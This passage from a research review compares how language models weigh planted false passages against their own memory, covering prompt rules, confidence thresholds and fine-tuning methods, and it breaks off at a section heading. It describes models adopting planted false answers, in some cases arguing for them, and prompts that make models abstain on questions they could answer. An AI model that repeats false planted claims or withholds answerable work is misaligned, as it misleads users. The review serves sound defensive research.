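To compare two prompts, Lai and Huang count the questions on which the model changed its behavior. If b is the number on which it gave the planted answer only under the second prompt, c the number on which it did so only under the first, and N the number of questions, the change in false-answer adoption is:

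Δ = 100 × (b − c) / N

For o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, switching from Baseline to Verify on older events gave b = 976, c = 6 and N = 1,825. The change was 100 × (976 − 6) / 1,825, or 53.2 percentage points.

### Events from before the cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. FutureBench has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested.

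| Model | False-answer adoption: Baseline | Verify | Accuracy with a true passage: Baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Verify made every model worse with both kinds of passage. The two models that had resisted false passages best under Baseline lost most of that resistance.

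The damage was mainly on questions the models could answer by themselves. o4-mini's adoption of the planted answer rose by 60.4 points on those questions and by 41.1 points on the others. For GPT-5.1, the increases were 37.3 and 13.9 points. DeepSeek-V3's adoption hardly changed on the questions it couldn't answer by itself, but it had already given the planted answer to 91.6% of them under Baseline. GPT-5.1 newly adopted the planted answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly before.

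With true passages, the models lost correct answers mostly by abstaining. Under Verify, GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers, 536 of them by declining to answer.

Both failures can happen on a single question. When asked which caucus US representatives Greene and Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" under Baseline with either the true or the false passage. Under Verify, it abstained when given the true passage and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when given the false one. Both failures occurred on 195 of the 877 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline, and on 186 of 958 for GPT-5.1.

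The passages may have caused some of the abstentions. Under Verify, every model gave the planted answer from false passages more often than the correct answer from true ones, both before and after the cutoffs. This could happen if some true passages supported their answers less clearly than the false ones did. The software checked that each true passage contained the answer, but Lai and Huang acknowledge that a passage can contain an answer without supporting it. Baseline lets a model fill such a gap from memory, whereas Verify tells it to abstain.

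### Why a check can miss a false passage

The Verify prompt instructs the model to check whether the passage is relevant, consistent and sufficient to answer the question, and a well-written false passage meets all three criteria. The model is also told to check whether the passage is trustworthy, but the passages name no source, so it can judge this only by comparing the text with its memory.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of them, and most of those answers repeated the wrong name planted in that passage. Asking the models to reason step by step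 about whether the context was sufficient lowered the rate only to 37.8%.

A prompt can make the comparison with memory explicit. Setiawan had the models answer again without passages, and the software abstained if a confident remembered answer disagreed with the first one. The models then answered only 13.3% of the questions with a misleading passage, but the share they answered with good passages also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%. From memory, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used for the misleading passages, so their memory was a poor standard for judging the text. The experiment shows that models often fail to detect a false passage, but it doesn't show that they were setting aside knowledge they had.

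FutureBench provides some evidence of that for o4-mini. Lai and Huang took 31 questions about recent events that the model had answered correctly from memory and under Baseline, but wrongly under Verify. For example, one question was about when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, and the false passage gave the date as October 2028 instead of October 2025. They asked o4-mini to say what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It still gave the passage's false answer to 27 of the 31 questions, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict, and in some of its longer responses it argued for the false claim.

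### Events from after the cutoffs

The other 1,802 questions concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, about which the models knew very little. Here the effect of Verify depends on the model:

| Model | False-answer adoption: Baseline | Verify | Accuracy with a true passage: Baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |
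| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |

Where adoption fell, the models mostly abstained instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the planted answer to 247 questions, but it answered only 4 of them correctly and abstained on the other 243. It also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly from true passages under Baseline. The prompt made the model more cautious overall but not much better at telling true passages from false ones.

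To separate priority from checking, Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. These are the rates of false-answer adoption:

| Model | Soft | Baseline | Passage-first | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7% | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
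| o4-mini | 69.0% | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% |

Passage-first, which contains no instruction to check, raised adoption in all five models. Switching from Passage-first to Verify lowered adoption in all five. The models reacted so differently to Verify because the relative sizes of these two changes varied. For Llama 4 Maverick, Passage-first raised adoption by 6.0 points and switching to Verify lowered it by 17.5. For o4-mini, Passage-first raised adoption by 15.1 points and switching to Verify lowered it by only 1.8.

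The decrease may come from the instruction to abstain rather than from the check. Passage-first lets a model fall back on memory if the passage is insufficient, while Verify tells it to abstain, which alone could turn some wrong answers into abstentions. The increase also appeared without an explicit ranking. When a shorter prompt told o4-mini to check whether the passage was reliable and sufficient, and to answer from its own knowledge if not, adoption was 89.5%, 7 points above Baseline. An instruction to answer from the passage once it passes a check may work much like a priority rule.

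Telling the models which source to rank first could also make little difference on these questions. Most models had no remembered answer to prefer, so they gave the planted answer over 90% of the time even under Baseline. Passage-first could do more harm on older events, where the models knew many of the answers, but Lai and Huang did not test it on those.

### Changing only the rule

Lai and Huang point out that their prompts vary in wording as well as in priority and checking, so no comparison isolates a single instruction. They also note that the questions are all in English and come with a single passage that names no source, so the results don't cover cases where several documents disagree. Whether a question counts as known depends on one response, and some questions about recent events ask for older facts, such as which office the Virginia politician Justin Fairfax held from 2018 to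 2022. Their only main test was the comparison of Baseline and Verify for o4-mini on recent events, and they treated the rest as exploratory.

Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the responses. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92.0% of a sample of 200 judgments and with 99.4% of the 6,314 judgments added for the four-prompt comparison. No person reviewed the disagreements.

The wording problem is smaller in *RAG-Stress*, where Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare two prompts that differ in a single clause. One makes the documents "the primary source of truth" and asks for an answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The other tells the model to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts. They changed one statement in a document to support a wrong answer, then tested 15 systems, each on questions it had answered correctly without documents.

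These results are for trivia questions and are averaged over three versions of each document, each with the answer in a different position. Search-R1 is a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine.

| System | False-answer adoption, memory first | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Search-R1 | 41.3% | 49.6% |

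Prompts that ranked the documents above memory raised adoption of the planted answers by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, compared with prompts that ranked memory first. The effect appeared in all 15 systems on medical exam questions in both English and Chinese. On the English questions, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer 9.8% of the time with memory first and 21.4% with the documents first. The gap stayed about the same size when Zhou, Chen and colleagues reworded both rules and tested them on two models. Reviewers approved 88.1% of a sample of 1,000 edited passages on every criterion, and the gap was slightly larger on the approved passages.

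These increases are much smaller than the 32 and 53 points that Verify caused in GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. The comparison suggests that the priority rule may not explain all of Verify's effect, although the models differ and one altered statement may be less persuasive than a whole false account.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that the documents-first rule did not measurably help two 8-billion-parameter models learn from correct documents. On questions the models had failed to answer correctly from memory, Llama 3 answered correctly with an unedited document 72.4% of the time under the memory-first rule and 70.4% under the documents-first rule. For Qwen3, the figures were 72.9% and 73.0%. On questions the models had answered correctly from memory, the documents-first rule made them adopt false answers more often, by 14.0 points for Llama 3 and 9.7 points for Qwen3.

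### Warning the model and putting memory first

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that pushes the other way. Adversarial-Aware warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge if the two disagree. On events from before the cutoffs, it changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point in every model. False-answer adoption fell throughout:

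| Model | Known questions: Baseline | With the warning | Unknown questions: Baseline | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 29.8% | 91.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 47.8% | 92.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 53.5% | 94.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 12.9% | 76.4% | 54.1% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 13.8% | 53.8% | 44.0% |

The Baseline prompt also ranks memory above the passage, but GPT-4.1 mini still gave the passage's false answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Wording the rule more forcefully lowered that share, though it remained above half.

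The drop in adoption relative to Baseline is better evidence that the warning works than the recovery counts Lai and Huang emphasize. They counted recoveries among questions that a model had answered correctly under Baseline but with the planted wrong answer under Verify. With the Adversarial-Aware warning, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 546 of its 552 such questions, and o4-mini 611 of its 707. Returning to Baseline would have recovered all of them, because only questions answered correctly under Baseline were included.

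The warning instructs the model to trust its own knowledge, so it can do little when the model can't answer from memory and has only the passage to go on. In that case, the prompt calls for using the passage "cautiously", but models still gave the planted answer in 44.0% to 84.5% of responses to unknown questions. On the 902 most recent questions, the warning lowered o4-mini's adoption of planted answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. Lai and Huang did not test the other models on those questions.

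The Soft prompt, which tells the model to weigh both sources and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong, did better for o4-mini, with 69.0% adoption of false passages. Lai and Huang did not test it with true passages, so its effect on their adoption is unknown. The Knowledge-Anchor prompt, which tells the model to settle on its own answer before considering the passage, did no better than Baseline, with 84.1% adoption.

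### What a context-only instruction gives up

A developer can go beyond ranking the passage above memory and forbid the model from using its memory at all. Current models nearly always follow this instruction when the document contains an answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested what happens when the documents don't contain one, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that runs on a computer with 8 GB of RAM. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context, and to say "Not enough information" if it couldn't.

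| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true passages on other subjects | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The model abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Abstaining obeyed the prompt, which is correct for a system that should always follow the passage but wrong for one that should follow it only when it is relevant.

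Even with ordinary retrieval, the model missed some questions that it answered correctly without passages. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with retrieved ones. The comparison isn't exact because the instructions also differed. The test used only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects, and retrieval should help more with facts the model hasn't learned.

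Fasolino also edited the retrieved passages, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it missed 0.4% with no edits, 35.7% with one edited passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The model adopted the false answer in only a minority of these failures. With three edited passages, it repeated a planted detail in 15.2% of runs and abstained in 62.9%. The edits were simple substitutions that sometimes left contradictions in the text, so more consistent edits might mislead the model more often.

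Larger studies also find that context-only instructions make models withhold answers. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about the video game Minecraft, and a context-only prompt made them decline many questions they could have answered.

The drawback is clearest when a passage is true but describes the wrong year, place or person. *MisleadQA* tested six models with such passages, for example giving California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question asked about 2015. Each model had answered the test questions correctly without a passage. With the passage and an ordinary prompt, the models still answered 56.8% correctly. When told to use only passages that apply to the question and otherwise abstain, they answered 7.0% correctly, and abstention rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. When the passage was about the right year but gave a false figure, the same instruction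 reduced how often the models gave the false answer only from 75.4% to 69.4%.

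## Training a model to weigh the passage against its own confidence

A prompt that ranks the passage above the model's memory, or the reverse, applies the same ranking to every question, even though a model may know some answers well and only guess at others. Huang and colleagues let the choice depend on the question. Their goal, situated faithfulness, is for the model to answer correctly whether the passage is right or wrong. The model should keep its remembered answer when it has good reason to be confident in it, and otherwise use the passage's answer.

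Their tests ask each question twice, once with a true passage and once with a false one, and average the two accuracies. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without a passage would score 60% if it ignored every passage and 50% if it copied every passage. Its maximum score would be 80%, which it would reach by copying every true passage and ignoring every false one.

These are the average scores on six datasets:

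| Model | Ignoring the passage | Ordinary prompt | Best fixed rule | Best reasoning prompt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 53.9 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.4 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 73.7 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o scored 17 points lower than it would have without any passages. Language models wrote or altered the false passages in five of the datasets. In the sixth, RedditQA, the false passages are real Reddit posts that contain a factual mistake.

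### A fixed rule or the model's own reasoning

For the fixed rules, software collects one answer from memory, a_m, and one from the passage, a_c. The most successful rule compares the model's confidence in the remembered answer with a threshold t:

answer = a_m if confidence(a_m) > t, otherwise a_c

Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, and t is 0.5 unless the developer tunes it. A similar rule that used confidence in the passage's answer did much worse. Huang and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For Llama 3, the figure was 67% to 81% for remembered answers, depending on the dataset, but only 49% to 58% for answers taken from passages. An answer is probably as easy to find in a clearly written false passage as in a true one.

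Even well-calibrated confidence may be useless to such a rule. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is well calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The reasoning prompts let the model decide whether to trust the document or its own answer. The short version warns that the document may not be trustworthy and asks for an answer. In the long version, the model sees both candidate answers, explains how it arrived at its own, checks the document against the facts it recalls, and chooses. Both GPT-4o models did better this way than with any fixed rule, while Llama 3 did worse. When asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, Llama correctly recalled that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted a passage that named Philadelphia.

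The order of the question and passage in the prompt also matters. With false passages, GPT-4o mini answered 48.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the question came before the passage and 33.3% when it came after. On RedditQA, the figures were 78.8% and 46.0%. Reordering the prompt is easy to try, but the comparison didn't include true passages, where relying more on memory could lower accuracy.

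### Preference training on opposing arguments

To improve Llama's reasoning, Huang and colleagues had it argue both for a passage and for its own remembered answer. When the remembered answer was wrong, they gave Llama a true passage and used its explanation of why the passage was right as the preferred response. For the rejected response, they told Llama, falsely, that its memory was right and the passage wrong, and had it argue for that. When the remembered answer was right, the argument for memory was preferred and the argument for the passage was rejected. They trained Llama using DPO with an extra term that keeps the preferred response probable, which DPO alone does not guarantee.

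The training set had about 17,900 questions from four datasets. It did not include ClashEval or FreshQA, which has some questions whose answers change over time.

| Dataset | No passage | True passage: ordinary prompt | After training | False passage: ordinary prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 96.0% | 85.3% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 98.3% | 89.3% | 14.3% | 42.7% |
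| Natural Questions | 42.7% | 87.3% | 76.3% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| RedditQA | 76.7% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 9.7% | 71.6% |
| FreshQA (unseen) | 32.7% | 91.3% | 70.0% | 2.7% | 29.3% |
| ClashEval (unseen) | 19.3% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The trained model did nearly as well with false passages as with none, so false passages displaced few of its correct answers. But it also rejected some true passages. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 points with true passages and rose by 32.1 with false ones, so the method raises overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of passages are false. On FreshQA, the share must exceed 44%. The overall score doesn't show this because it assumes that half of all passages are false, a much higher share than a good search engine would return.

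The gains on unseen data also depend on which prompt is the baseline. Relative to the same reasoning prompt without training, the overall score rose by 10.4 points on the four training datasets and 5.9 on the two unseen ones, FreshQA and ClashEval. Relative to the ordinary prompt, it rose by only 2.7 points on FreshQA and 0.4 on ClashEval.

When Llama was trained only on TriviaQA, arguments written by GPT-4o worked slightly worse than Llama's own. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's arguments cite facts Llama never learned, so imitating them encourages Llama to make things up. They also tried training Llama only to judge whether its remembered answers were correct. This made its judgments more accurate on the training datasets, but on RedditQA their accuracy fell from 78% to 33% because the trained model rejected 87% of its own correct answers.

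### Rewarding a remembered answer beside a false passage

Models rarely give the true answer when a believable passage contradicts it, which leaves reinforcement learning little to reward. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, deal with this by collecting answers before the model sees the passage. Their method, Knowledgeable-R1, works as follows:

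1. The model answers each question several times without the passage and several times with it.
2. Software takes the answers written without the passage and computes how probable they are when the passage is in the prompt.
3. It pools both sets of answers and compares each answer's reward R with the pool's average: A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable when the passage is present, and answers with a negative A less probable.

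Given the passage that falsely says Brazil borders Belarus and Romania, the model might answer "Brazil" all four times. Without the passage, it might answer "Ukraine" three times and "Moldova" once. Only the three "Ukraine" answers earn a reward of 1, so the mean reward across all eight answers is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each "Ukraine" answer gets A = +1.29, and each of the others gets −0.77. Ordinary GRPO would use only the four answers given with the passage, which are all wrong and so would provide no training signal.

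Lin and colleagues then shrink the penalty for wrong remembered answers by multiplying it by a factor β between 0.01 and 1. In training on ConFiQA, the dataset from the Context-DPO study, β fell to 0.01 within eight steps, at which point the penalty for "Moldova" would be only −0.008. Such a small penalty keeps memory available as a fallback but barely discourages wrong remembered answers.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, the adaptive penalty caused a fairly small loss of accuracy where the model's memory was wrong and the passage right. When they removed the penalty, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on multi-step questions in those cases rose from 69.1% to 72.7%. Where memory was right and the passage false, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 52.2%.

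The full method also got 22.6% of the multi-step questions right when the untrained model's answer and the passage were both wrong. A trained model can therefore exceed the ceiling on situated faithfulness, which depends on the untrained model's answers when asked directly. Training may improve recall or the reasoning that connects several facts.

### TRACE and its debates

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, returns to supervised fine-tuning. Its method, TRACE, builds training examples from debates between models. The target model first answers without the passage. It then proposes answers with the passage, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, criticizes them. A third model decides when to end the debate, which lasts at most five rounds.

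Software labels each example by the source that supports the correct answer: "internal" for memory, "external" for the passage, or "both". It discards examples that neither source supports. Correct answers become training targets, and up to two wrong answers from each debate become answers to avoid. Leaving out the weights for different kinds of example, the main loss is:

L = −log p(correct answer) − λ log(1 − p(wrong answer))

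The second term grows with p, the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. It adds 0.11λ when p is 0.1 and 2.30λ when p is 0.9. Two further terms discourage the model from ending its answer too early, because some fine-tuned models wrote "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom".

The tests cover five retrieval conditions. These are exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Passages | No passage | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Knowledgeable-R1 | TRACE |
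|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, single fact | 31.7 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 86.9 |
| Correct, multi-step | 27.7 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 90.9 |
| False, single fact | 32.3 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| False at one step | 25.9 | 13.5 | 24.9 | 43.9 | 47.6 |
| False at several steps | 25.8 | 8.1 | 21.1 | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| Self-contradictory | 29.7 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Irrelevant (pharmacist exam) | 64.5 | 62.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
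| Partly relevant (HotpotQA) | 20.9 | 20.4 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 29.3 |

TRACE outperforms Knowledgeable-R1 by the most when the prompt contains the correct answer. With false passages, it leads by 2 to 8 points, but for Llama 3.1 8B it trails by 5 points when one step is false. It is also weaker when the model has to combine information from several documents, some of them distracting, to answer.

Some of TRACE's lead comes from how the tests score answers. In one example, Knowledgeable-R1's "First Lady" counts as wrong because the answer key has "First Lady of the United States". Removing the terms against early stopping lowered TRACE's average on the ConFiQA tests from 65.5 to 61.4, while removing the debates lowered it only to 62.8. With false passages, the debates added only 0.5 to 3.2 points. The baseline scores are identical to those Lin and colleagues published, so differences in setup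 may account for part of the gap.

### Training on passages rewritten to mislead

Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, train a model to resist bad passages without measuring its confidence. They made false passages by having Llama 3.2 3B invent a plausible wrong answer and rewrite the retrieved documents to support it. For example, a rewritten document might place Pink Floyd's song "Time" on *Wish You Were Here* instead of *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

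Each prompt contains five documents, and software replaces each with a bad one at a set probability. The model learns two tasks from such prompts. In the first, it labels each document as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant or incorrect. In the second, it gives the true answer despite the bad documents. Tu and colleagues also trained versions on one task at a time, giving the labeling version ordinary questions with unaltered documents so that it could still answer. These are Llama 3.2 3B's average exact-match scores on three datasets:

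| Documents in the test | Untrained | Answering task only | Labeling plus ordinary questions | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.8 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| Each replaced by a false one with 40% probability | 32.8 | 39.9 | 41.3 | 44.2 |
| All false | 9.0 | 30.3 | 22.7 | 33.8 |

Labeling false documents seems to help mainly when some accurate ones remain. When all five are false, identifying them doesn't supply an answer, and training the model to answer anyway helps more.

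Given five false documents, the trained model scored higher than the untrained model did with no documents (26.5). It may have learned to recall facts better or to answer in the expected form. It may also have learned to recognize the style of the rewritten passages, since one model wrote them for both training and testing, and the questions came from the same three datasets. Tests on false documents by other writers would help separate these explanations.

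RbFT's training target is always the true answer, whether or not the model knew it. Like noisy fine-tuning, RbFT may therefore teach models to ignore passages that correct their memory.

### Confidence and correctness

Weighing a passage against confidence works only if the model is more confident when it is right. This seems to be partly true. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Llama followed a conflicting context on 83.0% of the questions it had answered wrongly without context and on 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. Jeripity Venkata found that six of eight models were more likely to follow a false document when their stated confidence was lower, though some confidence scores reflected the wording of the instruction more than the model's knowledge.

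The signal may be weakest when a model is most likely to be misled. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, models that mentioned a conflict were much more likely to keep their remembered answer. But the models mentioned conflicts least often on psychology questions, where the false documents misled them most.

Detecting that the passage and the model disagree doesn't show which is right either. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) demonstrates this with AdaCAD, which pushes the answer toward the passage in proportion to how much the passage changes the model's predictions. When the passage was false, the average push was 0.375 on questions Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly on its own and 0.367 on those it couldn't, so the size of the push didn't indicate which source was right. On the questions Llama could answer on its own, 69.7% of its answers were wrong when AdaCAD was used with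 a false passage, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

Pham Van and Tran argue that the right choice also depends on π, the share of passages in a given system that are right. For any method that ignores π, the expected score is a straight line between its scores on false and true passages:

S(π) = π × S(true) + (1 − π) × S(false)

The break-even point for Huang and colleagues' trained Llama is where two such lines cross. Pham Van and Tran instead let the user state π and adjust the probability that the passage's answer is right. In terms of odds, where π₀ is the share of right passages in the training data:

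new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose a system trained with π₀ = 25% gives the passage's answer even odds. If the user says that 90% of passages are right, the odds become 9 / (1/3) = 27 to 1, or about 96%. If the user says 10%, the probability drops to 25%.

How well the adjustment works depends on how accurate the model's initial confidence is. On GRACE, a test the researchers built from Wikidata facts, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5 35B, while the best alternative scored 29.4. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But on ClashEval's passages, the system's average confidence was 49% for answers that were right only 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, which the model mostly got wrong by itself, the system scored 2.0, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

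### Confident and out of date

A model can be confident because its answer used to be right. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this stale recall and distinguishes it from confabulation, in which the model names someone who never held the post. GPT-3.5's answer that Jack Dorsey ran Twitter was stale recall. Many training documents had presumably supported it, so a rule that favors confident memories could keep the old name and reject a correct passage about Elon Musk.

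This may explain part of the 21-point loss on FreshQA, though not all of the dataset's questions concern facts that change. The loss came from asking the model to weigh the passage against its memory, not from the training by Huang and colleagues. Using the same reasoning prompt and true passages, the model scored 66.0% before training and 70.0% after.

A model trained to resist false passages still accepts most corrections. After TRACE training, Qwen2.5 7B answered 86.9% of single-fact questions correctly when given correct passages, although the untrained model could answer only 31.7% from memory. The trained model must therefore have answered correctly on at least 81% of the questions the untrained model got wrong. But many of those errors were probably guesses, which are easier to correct than a well-learned fact that has changed.

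In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied cases where open models had learned both the older and newer versions of a fact but gave the older one by default. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. Detecting such cases automatically was much harder, with scores between 0.47 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

If a fact changed after training ended, only the passage can contain the new answer. The model is equally confident in the old answer whether the passage reports a real change or an invented one, so the system needs other evidence, such as the document's date and source.

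## Training on matched misleading, correct and irrelevant contexts

Training a model to resist false passages can make it reject true ones too, as happened with the Llama model Huang and colleagues trained. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on four versions of each question, with misleading, correct, irrelevant or no context. Their goal is selective trust, which means using correct context, resisting false context and ignoring irrelevant context. They built a benchmark called MIST to measure it and a training method called SCOPE to teach it. SCOPE uses the same DPO loss as Context-DPO but has the opposite target, since the preferred response always gives the true answer.

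### One question in four versions

In one MIST question, the model has to work out the fuel cost of driving to a town 200 km away and back. The car uses 6 liters per 100 km and fuel costs $2 a liter, so the trip takes 24 liters and costs $48. The misleading version gives the cost of driving one way.

| Version | Added context | Qwen3 4B before training | After SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | $48 | $48 |
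| Misleading | The official answer key gives 24 | $24 | $48 |
| Correct | The official answer key gives 48 | $48 | $48 |
| Irrelevant | The solutions at the back of the book leave this entry blank | $48 | $48 |

MIST has 1,000 such questions. Annotators adapted 800 from nine existing benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and wrote the other 200. They matched the correct and misleading contexts for each question in style and kind of source, and roughly in confidence, so a model can tell them apart only by judging the answer itself.

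In the published MIST examples, the context mostly states an answer without giving evidence for it. Sun and colleagues describe the misleading context as an answer-like cue rather than a competing source of knowledge. This makes MIST quite different from FutureBench, where a whole news account supports the false answer. A bare cue can still mislead a model. On a question about two subscription plans, Qwen3 4B left out a signup fee, calculated the wrong saving, and wrote that its result "aligns with the reference answer".

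### Counting the answers that a misleading context overturns

The main score is SC2W, short for signal-induced correct-to-wrong flipping. It covers only the questions a model answers correctly without context:

SC2W = (right when clean and wrong when misleading) / (right when clean)

Qwen3 4B answered 945 clean questions correctly and got 331 of those wrong with the misleading context, so its SC2W is 331 / 945, or 35.0%.

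Unlike false-answer adoption, SC2W counts any wrong answer, including one the misleading context didn't suggest. This can distort the results for weak models such as Qwen2.5 0.5B, which answered 395 clean questions correctly. Its SC2W of 50.1% means it got about 198 of those wrong when given a misleading cue. It still answered 323 questions correctly with the cue, so about 126 of those must have been questions it had previously got wrong. A cue toward a wrong answer is unlikely to have helped, so much of this model's SC2W probably reflects guessing.

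Sun and colleagues tested 23 models without further training. Accuracy fell for every one, by 17.1 points on average. These are some of the results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Misleading accuracy | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% | 76.6% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 24.6% |
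| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3% | 61.5% | 26.6% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 39.7% |

Accuracy on the clean questions did little to protect a model from losing correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate on them than Opus 4.8, but lost twice as large a share of its correct answers.

The apparent source of the cue made a large difference. GPT-5.5's SC2W was 25.5% when the misleading context looked like a retrieved document, 18.3% for an answer key, 2.6% for a forum post and zero for a user's own belief. Each question comes with only one kind of source, so some of this difference may be due to question difficulty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and also found that a credible outside source changed models' answers far more often than the user's own opinion did, in four newer models including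 Claude Opus 5.

### How SCOPE builds its pairs

SCOPE's training data come from the mistakes of the model that is about to be trained:

1. Sun and colleagues prepared 5,000 questions in the same four versions, none of them from MIST.
2. They ran the model on the misleading versions. Each complete wrong response became a rejected response.
3. They ran the same model on the clean version. If it answered correctly, that response became the preferred one.
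4. If it had no usable correct response, they ran the misleading version again with a private note to help the model. They kept a correct response only if it did not mention the note.
5. They placed the same pair of responses after all four versions of the prompt.

For the fuel question, the preferred response works out $48 and the rejected one settles on $24. The model learns to favor the first response whether the answer key gives 24, gives 48, is blank or is missing. Each version has the same weight in the loss:

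L = ¼ (L_misleading + L_clean + L_correct + L_irrelevant)

When all the training contexts are misleading, the preferred response always disagrees with the context, so the model could lower its loss by learning to reject whatever answer the context gives. Doing so would raise the loss on correct contexts, where the preferred response agrees with the context. Sun and colleagues fixed the equal weights in advance and did not tune them on MIST.

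Because every version uses the same question, the model also can't infer the right behavior from the question's source, as it could in the PFaithBench experiments. The final data had 1,393 questions for Qwen3 4B and 2,360 for Llama 3.2 3B, with four pairs per question.

### Results for two small models

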